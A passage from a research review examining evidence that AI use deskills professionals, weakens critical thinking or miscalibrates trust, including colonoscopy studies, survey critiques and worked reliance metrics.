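The Norwegian result is also less certain than its interval suggests, because six doctors did all the colonoscopies and their rates changed in very different ways. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The thousands of colonoscopies make the result precise for these six doctors, but much less so for endoscopists in general.

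If both results are right, timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after AI is removed. The last phase of the Norwegian study went on for months, so a brief drop at its start would hardly affect the average. This would reassure a clinic that gives up AI, but not one that uses it in some rooms and not others, which is closer to the Polish case.

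The studies also counted different things. Computer-aided detection mostly helps doctors find small growths, so those may be the ones they start to miss without it. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 mm or larger, so it could have missed such a loss, but larger polyps are more likely to matter. Doctors judged the size by eye, which adds some error.

AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, perhaps because they ignored the boxes. If so, they had little reason to become dependent on it, and the result may be weak evidence about doctors who rely on AI heavily.

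### Three years in Japan

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for longer, at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to the same number done without it, all from 2021 to 2023. The study included 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary*, 2026). Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% improved in their unaided colonoscopies, and the others showed no significant change.

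These doctors also switched between AI and unaided work, so the result is some evidence against Pedersen and colleagues' explanation of the fall in the Polish study. But the doctors might have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also says the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

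More worryingly, Henry and East noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients. This seems more likely, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and would be hard to overlook. Henry and East also mention high-grade adenomas, but the counts were 79 and 72, a small difference for groups of equal size.

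### Other professions

Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because clinics already count what doctors find. Pedersen and colleagues used Norway's national registry of colonoscopies. Most jobs have no such record of how well people work unaided.

Sánchez searched four medical databases in mid-2026 for studies of doctors in any specialty, including studies of how they performed unaided after using AI. The review includes only one study of that kind, the Polish one, and none of radiologists or pathologists. It may have missed others, since it omits the Norwegian and Japanese studies.

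Radiology does have excellent evidence on how well radiologists perform with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. But the published analyses don't show how well those radiologists would now read scans without AI. Experiments in which wrong AI advice misleads clinicians don't show this either, because they test clinicians who still have AI advice.

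*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that studies show AI degrading the abilities of software engineers as well as physicians. However, the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had. To show deskilling, a study would have to test experienced engineers on work they could do before they had AI, such as debugging in a language they know well. METR had trouble recruiting developers to work without AI, which suggests that such a study would be difficult to run.

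There seems to be no comparable measurement for accountants. For pilots, there is older evidence about automation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann for the claim that too much automation has weakened manual flying skills. This makes deskilling by AI more plausible, but autopilots differ from chatbots, and flying a plane by hand is quite different from judging an image or a set of accounts.

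Surveys of professionals' worries are much easier to find. Lenharo reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* describes an international survey of how lung specialists see the same risk. These surveys show what professionals want to protect, but people are poor judges of their own skill loss. The Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice, and a doctor who misses more polyps won't notice either unless someone keeps count. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record detection rates separately for work with and without AI, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off.

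## Does AI use weaken critical thinking?

People seem to think less critically while using AI, at least for some tasks. There is much weaker evidence that AI use makes them lose the inclination to think critically, and almost no direct evidence that it makes them lose the ability.

The transport office example shows how these claims differ. An analyst who signs an AI draft on a busy day without asking about the school holidays has thought less while using AI. But she has kept the disposition to think critically if she still questions reports that colleagues write without AI, and she has kept the ability if she can still find the flaw when her manager asks about it.

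News reports often conflate these claims. In a Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains*, Berger (2025) presented "atrophied and unprepared" minds as the warning of a new study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The phrase appears only in the study's introduction, in a summary of Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The researchers asked workers how they think while using AI and did not test for atrophy.

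### Thinking less while using AI

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had done any critical thinking. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

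The workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples (59%). They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI. The coefficient was −0.69 in log odds, so each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of critical thinking by

e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

For example, a 60% chance of critical thinking would fall to about 43%. By contrast, each extra point of workers' confidence in their ability to do the task raised the odds of critical thinking by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's work raised them by about 36%. A worker's general trust in AI made no detectable difference. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude that confidence can go with more or less critical thinking, depending on what the person is confident about.

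Thinking less critically isn't always a mistake. One worker had ChatGPT make a passage sound more professional and gave it no further thought, knowing that it could do this easily. That seems reasonable. Another, a salesperson who risked being fired for missing a daily quota, had no time to consider the output. The survey did not record whether the AI's work was any good, so it can't show whether workers' confidence in it was justified.

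Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed the effort of six mental activities. People reported less effort in most examples, from 55% for evaluating ideas to 79% for understanding and organising them. The researchers point out that people may have thought just as much but felt supported, handed some of the thinking to the AI, or thought less overall. People may also have confused the effort of critical thinking with effort in general. And to judge the change, they had to remember or imagine how hard the task would have been without AI.

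Lee and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people using AI spend less effort gathering information and solving problems, and more effort verifying information and fitting the AI's answer to their needs. One nurse, for instance, had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and then compared it with her hospital's guidelines. The ratings partly support this conclusion. Evaluation took more effort than before in 16% of examples, compared with 4% for recalling information. But even evaluation became easier far more often than it became harder, so for most tasks people seem to have saved more effort than the extra checking added.

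The 59% is hard to interpret because the workers had a broad idea of critical thinking. One teacher's example was noticing that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changing the prompt. Before the questions began, the researchers had shown everyone examples of critical thinking, including checking the tone of an email. Such checks are useful quality control, but they differ from judging whether evidence supports a claim.

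### When AI makes people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that test more directly whether AI changes how people judge what they know. Everyone got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In each experiment, some participants, chosen at random, had advice from an AI. The advice was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked details that are rarely written about online.

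In the first four experiments (1a to 3), these people could choose whether to ask for the advice. In the fifth (Experiment 4), the advice appeared automatically. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
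| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Experiment 2, without money at stake, people with AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. The people with AI were still more confident, with an average confidence of 76 compared with 30 for those without it.

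Putting money at stake helped a little. People who could lose money asked for advice less often and gave more right answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

People without AI were not especially good at knowing their limits either. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Experiment 2, people with money at stake and no AI were right 33% of the time, so they would have done better on average by declining every question.

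The fall in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what participants could reasonably believe, and AI is often right about films. Three stronger models that the researchers tried were frequently correct on every question except the hardest. Someone who has no idea what colour a uniform was has more reason to answer after getting a plausible suggestion. None of the experiments compared AI with advice from a friend or a search engine, which might have had the same effect.

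Still, the rise in confidence is worrying. A person who couldn't remember the uniform can judge the AI's answer only by its fluency and the AI's general record. In earlier experiments on what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", people also grew more confident as wrong advice made them less accurate, but those experiments didn't measure whether people would decline to answer. All of these effects occurred while people had the advice, so they don't show that anyone became less willing to admit ignorance afterwards.

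### Losing the disposition

The most widely cited evidence for a lasting change is *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom. It reports that frequent AI users have weaker critical thinking "abilities" and that the questionnaire included items from Halpern's critical thinking test. But the eight published questions on critical thinking all ask people to describe or rate themselves, for example on how often they compare several sources, and none gives them a problem to solve. At best, the survey measures how inclined people believe they are to think critically.

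Four of the scale's eight questions are about how people think when they use information from AI, such as whether they question the assumptions behind it. Someone who has come to trust a chatbot, rightly or wrongly, would score lower on these even if they were as critical of newspapers and colleagues as before.

The size of the link is also unclear. The paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure doesn't fit the paper's own regression, which uses AI use, education and other factors to predict critical thinking and explains 24% of the variation in scores. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone explains

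0.68² ≈ 46%

and adding more factors can't reduce this, as long as the scores are the same. The published regression also leaves out age. Younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower, so age could be responsible for some of the link.

Gerlich's best-known claim is that cognitive offloading explains much of the link. A mediation analysis splits an association into a part that runs through a third factor and a part that doesn't:

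total (−0.42) = through offloading (−0.25) + remainder (−0.17)

On these figures, offloading accounts for about 60% of the association. But the questions about offloading cover habits like using Google, keeping reminders on a phone and depending on digital devices, and don't mention AI. One of the two published correlations between AI use and offloading is 0.89, so high that the two sets of questions may largely measure the same thing. The calculation also assumes that AI use comes first, offloading second and weaker critical thinking last. If uncritical people offload more and therefore use more AI, a mediation analysis could produce a similar split.

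In September 2025 the journal published *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025), which replaced a table of results for "deep thinking activities" that had been a copy of the table for critical thinking scores. The conclusions are unaffected, according to the notice. But the replacement table still has the same figures for education, gender and unexplained variation as the critical thinking table. Two different outcomes would almost never produce identical results, so at least one of the tables probably still contains an error. The text also cites the critical thinking table as evidence for an effect of AI use, though AI use isn't one of the factors in that table. These problems don't show that the correlation is false, but they are a good reason not to rely on its exact size.

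In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used better-tested questionnaires to survey 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Their critical thinking scale explicitly measures disposition, covering openness to other views and scepticism about evidence. They also measured how much students monitor their own understanding (reflection) and how much they need to understand why something is true.

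Their model is a chain in which trust in AI leads to routine use, and routine use leads to less thinking. Students whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI 0.64 standard deviations more. Those whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Multiplying along the chain gives the link from trust to critical thinking:

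0.64 × (−0.41) ≈ −0.26

Some of the other published figures are inconsistent. For example, the estimate for the chain from trust to reflection is −0.39, which is outside its own confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45.

Choudhuri and colleagues want to know whether routine AI use makes people generally unwilling to think, beyond leading them to skip the effort on a particular problem. Their survey can't fully separate the two because it asked about habits in coursework. A student who hands half her coursework to ChatGPT will truthfully report that she reflects less on coursework, but she may be as thoughtful as ever about everything else.

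### Which came first?

A bigger problem is that both surveys collected responses from people only once, so they can't rule out reverse causation. Choudhuri and colleagues chose to draw the arrow in their model from AI use to critical thinking, and they say they report associations, not causation.

Suppose Maya and Tom took the same questionnaire at school in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Maya, who keeps working on a proof until she sees why it works, scored 4.2 out of 5 for reflection. Tom, who was happy once he had the right answer, scored 2.1. At university, Tom does nearly all of his problem sets with ChatGPT because he never enjoyed them, while Maya seldom uses it because she likes working things out. When they take the questionnaire again in 2025, their scores are the same as before.

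If people who already reflected less became heavier AI users, a 2025 survey could find a strong link between heavy AI use and low reflection even though AI had changed nobody. Researchers would need the same people's scores from before they used AI, such as from 2021, to detect this. A third factor could also create the link. For example, a student with a night job has less time to think about her coursework and more reason to hand it to a chatbot.

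Some evidence suggests that how critically people think when using AI depends partly on their existing disposition. In Lee and colleagues' survey, workers with a stronger general tendency to reflect on their work were more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI, with odds about 70% higher for each standard deviation increase in that tendency. This is a correlation, so it doesn't rule out that AI use affects how much people tend to reflect, and both could be true.

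Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference in these links between students with more and less experience of AI, and took this as a sign that experience doesn't protect people. The result could also be evidence that AI doesn't gradually weaken students' habits of thought, since if it did, one might expect the links to be stronger among those who had used it for longer. But 299 students divided into two groups are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

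Following the same students for several years would let researchers compare each student with their earlier self, rather than comparing Maya with Tom. But if a student took a night job and started using ChatGPT in the same month, researchers still couldn't separate the effects of the two.

### Losing the ability

To test whether people have lost the ability to think critically, researchers have to give them problems to solve without AI. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and gave them seven short reasoning questions to answer without AI. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (correlation −0.36).

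With 22 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to slightly above zero. Only 20 of the 22 reported working entirely without AI. The questions were puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and had the same drawbacks. Even a precise result would not show that AI use weakens critical thinking, since impatient people may always have done badly on trick questions.

The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues is probably the closest to a randomised test of critical thinking, because working out how one author would respond to another's argument is a large part of that ability. People who had just practised with GPT-5 did worse without it than those who had practised alone. As with the fractions, this could reflect lower effort or less practice.

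None of these studies randomly assigned people to use AI for months and then gave them an established critical thinking test to take without AI. According to *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a research workshop summary, work on which features of AI cause changes in critical thinking is important and still under way.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) argues that researchers have mainly relied on general critical thinking tests that predate generative AI and don't capture skills such as noticing errors in fluent text. Someone could do well on a test of short arguments and still miss a false claim in a polished 20-page report. The paper proposes a scale that measures critical thinking about AI specifically, which makes it more relevant to AI users but less suitable for comparing them with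 people who have never used AI.

In a survey by the American research organisation RAND, 67% of students said that AI harms critical thinking. This isn't evidence that they are right, because students can misjudge how AI affects them. The pupils in the Turkish trial who learned less with a chatbot did not notice. The students surveyed may also have been thinking of their classmates, or repeating what they had read in the news.

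Microsoft Research, where six of Lee's seven-person team worked, cites evidence that people put less effort into critical thinking when they use AI, then makes a separate claim by warning of the risk of weakening "our cognitive 'muscles.'" The warning may be right, since skills fade without practice. But nobody knows how much practice a person needs to keep judging arguments well, and people who use AI at work can still practise in meetings, when they read the news and when they disagree with their families.

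### AI as a questioning partner

AI might encourage critical thinking by asking people questions instead of giving them answers. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "provocateur" that challenges students' assumptions, or a system that makes them reconcile conflicting AI answers. Microsoft Research says it is designing similar tools, which it also has a commercial reason to promote. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged logic better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions instead of statements. This is evidence that such tools can help people think while they use them, but not that the benefit lasts after they stop.

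In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) tried the idea for a semester in an American undergraduate statistics course. Students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then wrote down how their thinking had changed. The instructors had told ChatGPT to act as a Socratic partner, and they graded students on how well they used it. Students took the Watson-Glaser critical thinking test before and after the course.

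| Part of the Watson-Glaser test | Average percentile before | Average percentile after |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | 44 | 37 |
| Evaluating arguments | 36 | 36 |
| Recognising assumptions | 33 | 37 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Zahra and colleagues write that a semester of this teaching "does not move standardized critical thinking", but only 14 students took both tests, and their scores varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real gain or loss. It also had no control group, so even a clear change might not have been caused by ChatGPT.

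The students did report more confidence on all ten questions about statistics and AI tools, and before correction for multiple comparisons, their ratings of their own AI skills rose on eight of nine scales. Some of this improvement is probably real, since they had just taken a statistics course. But their confidence in choosing the right statistical test rose from 1.6 to 2.8 on a three-point scale, while their scores on a test of evaluating arguments stayed the same. Surveys such as those by Gerlich and by Choudhuri and colleagues rely on this kind of self-rating, which can evidently change without any measurable change in critical thinking.

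The course also shows how hard it is to get people to use AI as a partner. Of the 442 messages students sent ChatGPT, 37% described the assignment and 22% asked in general terms for improvements to their work. Only 12% involved what the researchers classed as higher-order thinking, although the instructors had designed the course to encourage it and graded students on how they used the AI.

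## How is trust calibration measured?

To measure trust calibration, researchers need to know how much a person trusts an AI system and how reliable the system is. Questionnaires measure only the person's trust, and how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether it was right. Better measures compare how people act when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. These measures work well in laboratory tasks where the AI makes many mistakes, but much less well in ordinary work, where it makes few.

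### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000 for automated systems in general. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists its 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-statement version, which people can rate repeatedly during a task.

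The scores respond to large differences in how well a system works. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of AI systems behaving well or badly. On the positive statements, a chatbot averaged 4.57 when it behaved well and 2.00 when it behaved badly. But we can't tell whether 4.57 was the right amount of trust, because a score from 1 to 7 has no equivalent in error rates. If the transport analyst gives a 5 to a system that is right 80% of the time, she might trust it too much, too little or the right amount.

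Researchers also disagree about whether the questionnaire measures one thing or two. Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust were not perfect opposites (correlation −0.70) and advise reporting them separately. Someone might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of statements but still consider a single score usable. They point out that the two groups may appear only because people respond differently to negative wording.

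Self-reports also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who follow advice more often are also not necessarily better at judging when to follow it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its advice both when it was right and when it was wrong.

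In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort trust measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Behavioural measures have an advantage for calibration because researchers can check each decision against the right answer.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people agree with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as

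agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

People can agree with an AI without relying on it. Suppose a person and an AI each get 90% of a set of yes/no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the questions even if the person never sees the AI's answers.

To find out whether the advice made a difference, researchers use the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people take advice from each other. The person (the judge) gives an answer, sees the answer of the AI (the advisor), and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, and 20 of them asked for a first answer before showing the advice. This makes it possible to count only the cases in which the advice could have changed someone's mind:

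switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's

For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure of how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the analyst first estimates that delays fell by 4%, the AI's figure is 12% and she settles on 10%, the weight is (10 − 4) ÷ (12 − 4) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If her first estimate equals the AI's, the weight is undefined.

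Neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice depends on whether the advice was good. If delays really fell by 11%, the analyst was right to move from 4% to 10%. If they fell by 5%, the move increased her error from 1 to 5 percentage points, but the weight is 0.75 in both cases.

### One hundred decisions

In this invented example, the analyst answers 100 yes/no questions about whether delays fell on particular bus routes, using the judge-advisor design.

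| Who was right at first? | Questions | What the analyst did next | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Kept her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switched in 24, held firm in 6 | 24 |
| Only the analyst | 10 | Switched in 6, held firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Kept her answer | 0 |

Her final accuracy is 78%, assuming she never changes her answer when the AI gives the same one. This is much better than the 60% she would have scored alone, but slightly worse than the AI's 80%.

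The traditional measures of over-reliance and under-reliance use all the advice she received:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = (10 + 6) ÷ 20 = 80%

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%

However, in 10 of the 16 cases of over-reliance, the analyst had already given the same wrong answer herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer matched the advice, and define two other measures:

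relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases in which only the AI was right at first = 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8

relative self-reliance = times the person held firm against wrong advice ÷ cases in which only the person was right at first = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

By these measures, she over-relied in 60% of the cases in which she could have, and under-relied in 20%. Her over-reliance rate is 80% under the other definition, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which definition each one uses. Raees and Papangelis describe a third scheme, in which correcting a wrong answer on the AI's advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

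Schemmer and colleagues also work out when a person with AI advice will do better than the AI alone:

relative self-reliance × cases in which only the person was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases in which only the AI was right

For the analyst, the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.2 × 30 = 6. She corrected four of the AI's mistakes but rejected six of its correct answers, so she finished two points behind it.

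### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong advice?

Both sets of measures suggest that the analyst's main problem is over-reliance. Yet if she had accepted all of the AI's advice, she would have scored 80% instead of 78%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published experiments. People with AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should rely on it more, but most of their errors count as over-reliance under the usual definitions.

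Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The analyst and the AI disagreed 40 times. She accepted its advice in 30 of these cases, and it was right in 30, so she followed it the right number of times, but not always in the right cases. If she had followed it in exactly the 30 cases where it was right, she would have scored 90%, so her 12-point loss came entirely from accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

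This assumes that she had some way to tell when the AI was wrong. If the questions gave her no clue, her best policy would have been to accept all of the AI's advice, and by keeping her own answer ten times she relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar distinction between sensitivity and bias. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. For the cases in which the analyst and the AI disagreed, her hit rate is 0.8 and her false alarm rate is 0.6. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

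sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) ≈ −0.55

A sensitivity of zero means someone can't tell good advice from bad at all, and a negative bias means they lean towards accepting advice. Suppose a sceptical colleague accepts only 40% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. His sensitivity is also 0.59, but his bias is +0.55, and he ends up with 50 + 12 + 8 = 70 right answers. A course that made him more trusting could raise his score to the analyst's 78 without making him any better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

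Considering the two rates together can change how we interpret a result. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI's advice came without explanations, people whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice 72% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people whose first answer was wrong also rejected right advice 70% of the time, so most people seem to have just stuck with their first answer.

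In one experiment, showing people which words had influenced the AI raised their acceptance of right advice from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05), with no clear change for wrong advice. This could mean that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no sign of that. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (38%) and without them (40%). The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not clearly differ between right and wrong advice.

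### Confidence and accuracy

A more direct way to measure calibration is to ask people how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right. Researchers then sort the answers into groups and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average stated confidence − share actually right|)

Suppose the analyst gives each of 100 claims in AI drafts an 80% chance of being right. Half are figures, of which 48 are right, and half are claims about causes, of which 32 are right. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence. That puts all 100 claims in one group, and since 80 of them are right, her calibration error is zero. Grouping them by type of claim gives

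0.5 × |80 − 96| + 0.5 × |80 − 64| = 16 percentage points

The analyst is right about the system on average but wrong about each of its two tasks. Lee and See would call this poor specificity. A low calibration error is therefore reassuring only if the groups separate tasks the AI does well from tasks it does badly. The groups also have to be large, because with 50 claims in each, even a perfectly calibrated person would typically show a gap of four or five percentage points by chance.

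Researchers can use the same formula for people's confidence in their own final answers, but this doesn't measure whether their trust in the AI is well calibrated. A person may know exactly how often a chatbot is right and still be overconfident about the answers they reach with it.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes how they behave. They have already thought about the question and may be reluctant to change their answer. At work, an analyst usually sees the AI's draft before she has formed an opinion. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite evidence that answering first may reduce over-reliance. They think answering first could also explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. As an alternative, they suggest predicting people's first answers from the answers of others who did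 the task without AI, though this would also be an approximation.

AI systems in laboratory studies also tend to make far more mistakes than they would in normal use. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment could classify 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was. People were right about 55% of the time on their own, so accepting nearly all of the AI's advice would have been sensible at its usual 86% accuracy, but it counted as severe over-reliance in the experiment.

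In real work, the difficulty is that errors are too rare. Relative self-reliance depends only on cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. The analyst had ten of these, so her score of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69. To estimate an over-reliance rate of around 60% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

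such cases. If they come up once in every 10 decisions, this takes about 920 decisions. If a better AI makes them a hundred times rarer, it takes about 92,000. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, in which case the over-reliance rate would rise even if people checked as carefully as before.

Most of these measures also assume that each question has one right answer and that people either accept or reject the AI's answer. An analyst who keeps 58 of the 60 figures in an AI's draft, corrects two and rewrites the recommendation has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the draft. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely explored measures for generative AI. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI, so even the results on simple decisions may not apply to professionals using real systems.

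### Reliance drills

An organisation that sees too few AI errors to measure over-reliance can introduce errors deliberately. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly makes an AI's output worse and observes whether staff notice. They compare the drills to the fake phishing emails companies use to test employees. The organisation can edit the output by hand or instruct the AI to give misleading answers. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false but convincing answer to a question about a heart sound, its answer attributed the sound to the wrong heart condition and included a made-up explanation.

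In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted mistake that is small but medically important. The system blocks outgoing emails during a drill and tells any doctor who tries to send the faulty draft what they missed. Doctors can suspend the drills when a reply is urgent. Afterwards, the organisation looks for side effects, such as anxious staff, doctors who have become too sceptical of AI, or people who have switched to unmonitored chatbots. Where a planted error could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in training exercises.

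This proposal has not produced results yet. Hunter and colleagues suggest testing it on at least 150 medical students, some of whom would get one or two planted errors and feedback on how they responded. The trial would measure whether those students relied on the AI less when it was wrong, and whether they also started to reject good advice.

Drills would probably be better at assessing a department than an individual doctor. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day for 220 days a year would face about 11 drills, so collecting 92 would take more than eight years. Twenty doctors would together face about 220 drills in one year. Hunter and colleagues would flag a doctor as potentially over-reliant after one missed error, but even a doctor who catches 90% of errors will miss some.

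A drill alone also can't show why a doctor missed the error. Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they would have done better without AI, and a doctor who didn't know the relevant fact might have made the same mistake unaided. Testing doctors on similar questions without AI would help to distinguish over-reliance from a lack of knowledge. The organisation should also count how often doctors reject sound drafts, since a doctor who rejects every draft would pass every drill.

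As AI improves, the drills could distort doctors' trust in it. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one draft in 10,000 and the organisation plants one in every 1,000 drafts, ten out of eleven mistakes doctors see will be planted. Doctors would then learn how often the organisation runs drills, which is of little use for judging the AI. Planting fewer errors would reduce this problem but also provide less data.

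Even an accurate over-reliance rate isn't a measure of harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break down the expected loss from each decision:

expected loss = chance that the AI fails × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

A drill helps to estimate the middle term, because a person usually has to miss a failure before it can do harm. Suppose an AI drafts emails to patients and makes a mistake in 1% of them. If doctors miss 60% of the mistakes, 6 faulty emails per 1,000 reach patients. A better AI makes a mistake in 0.1% of drafts, but the doctors check less and miss 90% of the mistakes. Their over-reliance has increased by half, but fewer than 1 faulty email per 1,000 now reaches a patient.

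## Does people's trust in AI match its reliability, and does use change it?

In experiments, people who consult an AI usually accept its answer, whether it is right or wrong, and having an AI makes them more confident. They also ignore some good advice, particularly when they consider themselves experts. Their reliance matches the AI's accuracy better if they soon find out whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, a few wrong answers hardly change how much they rely on it. There is very little evidence about what happens over months.

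### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

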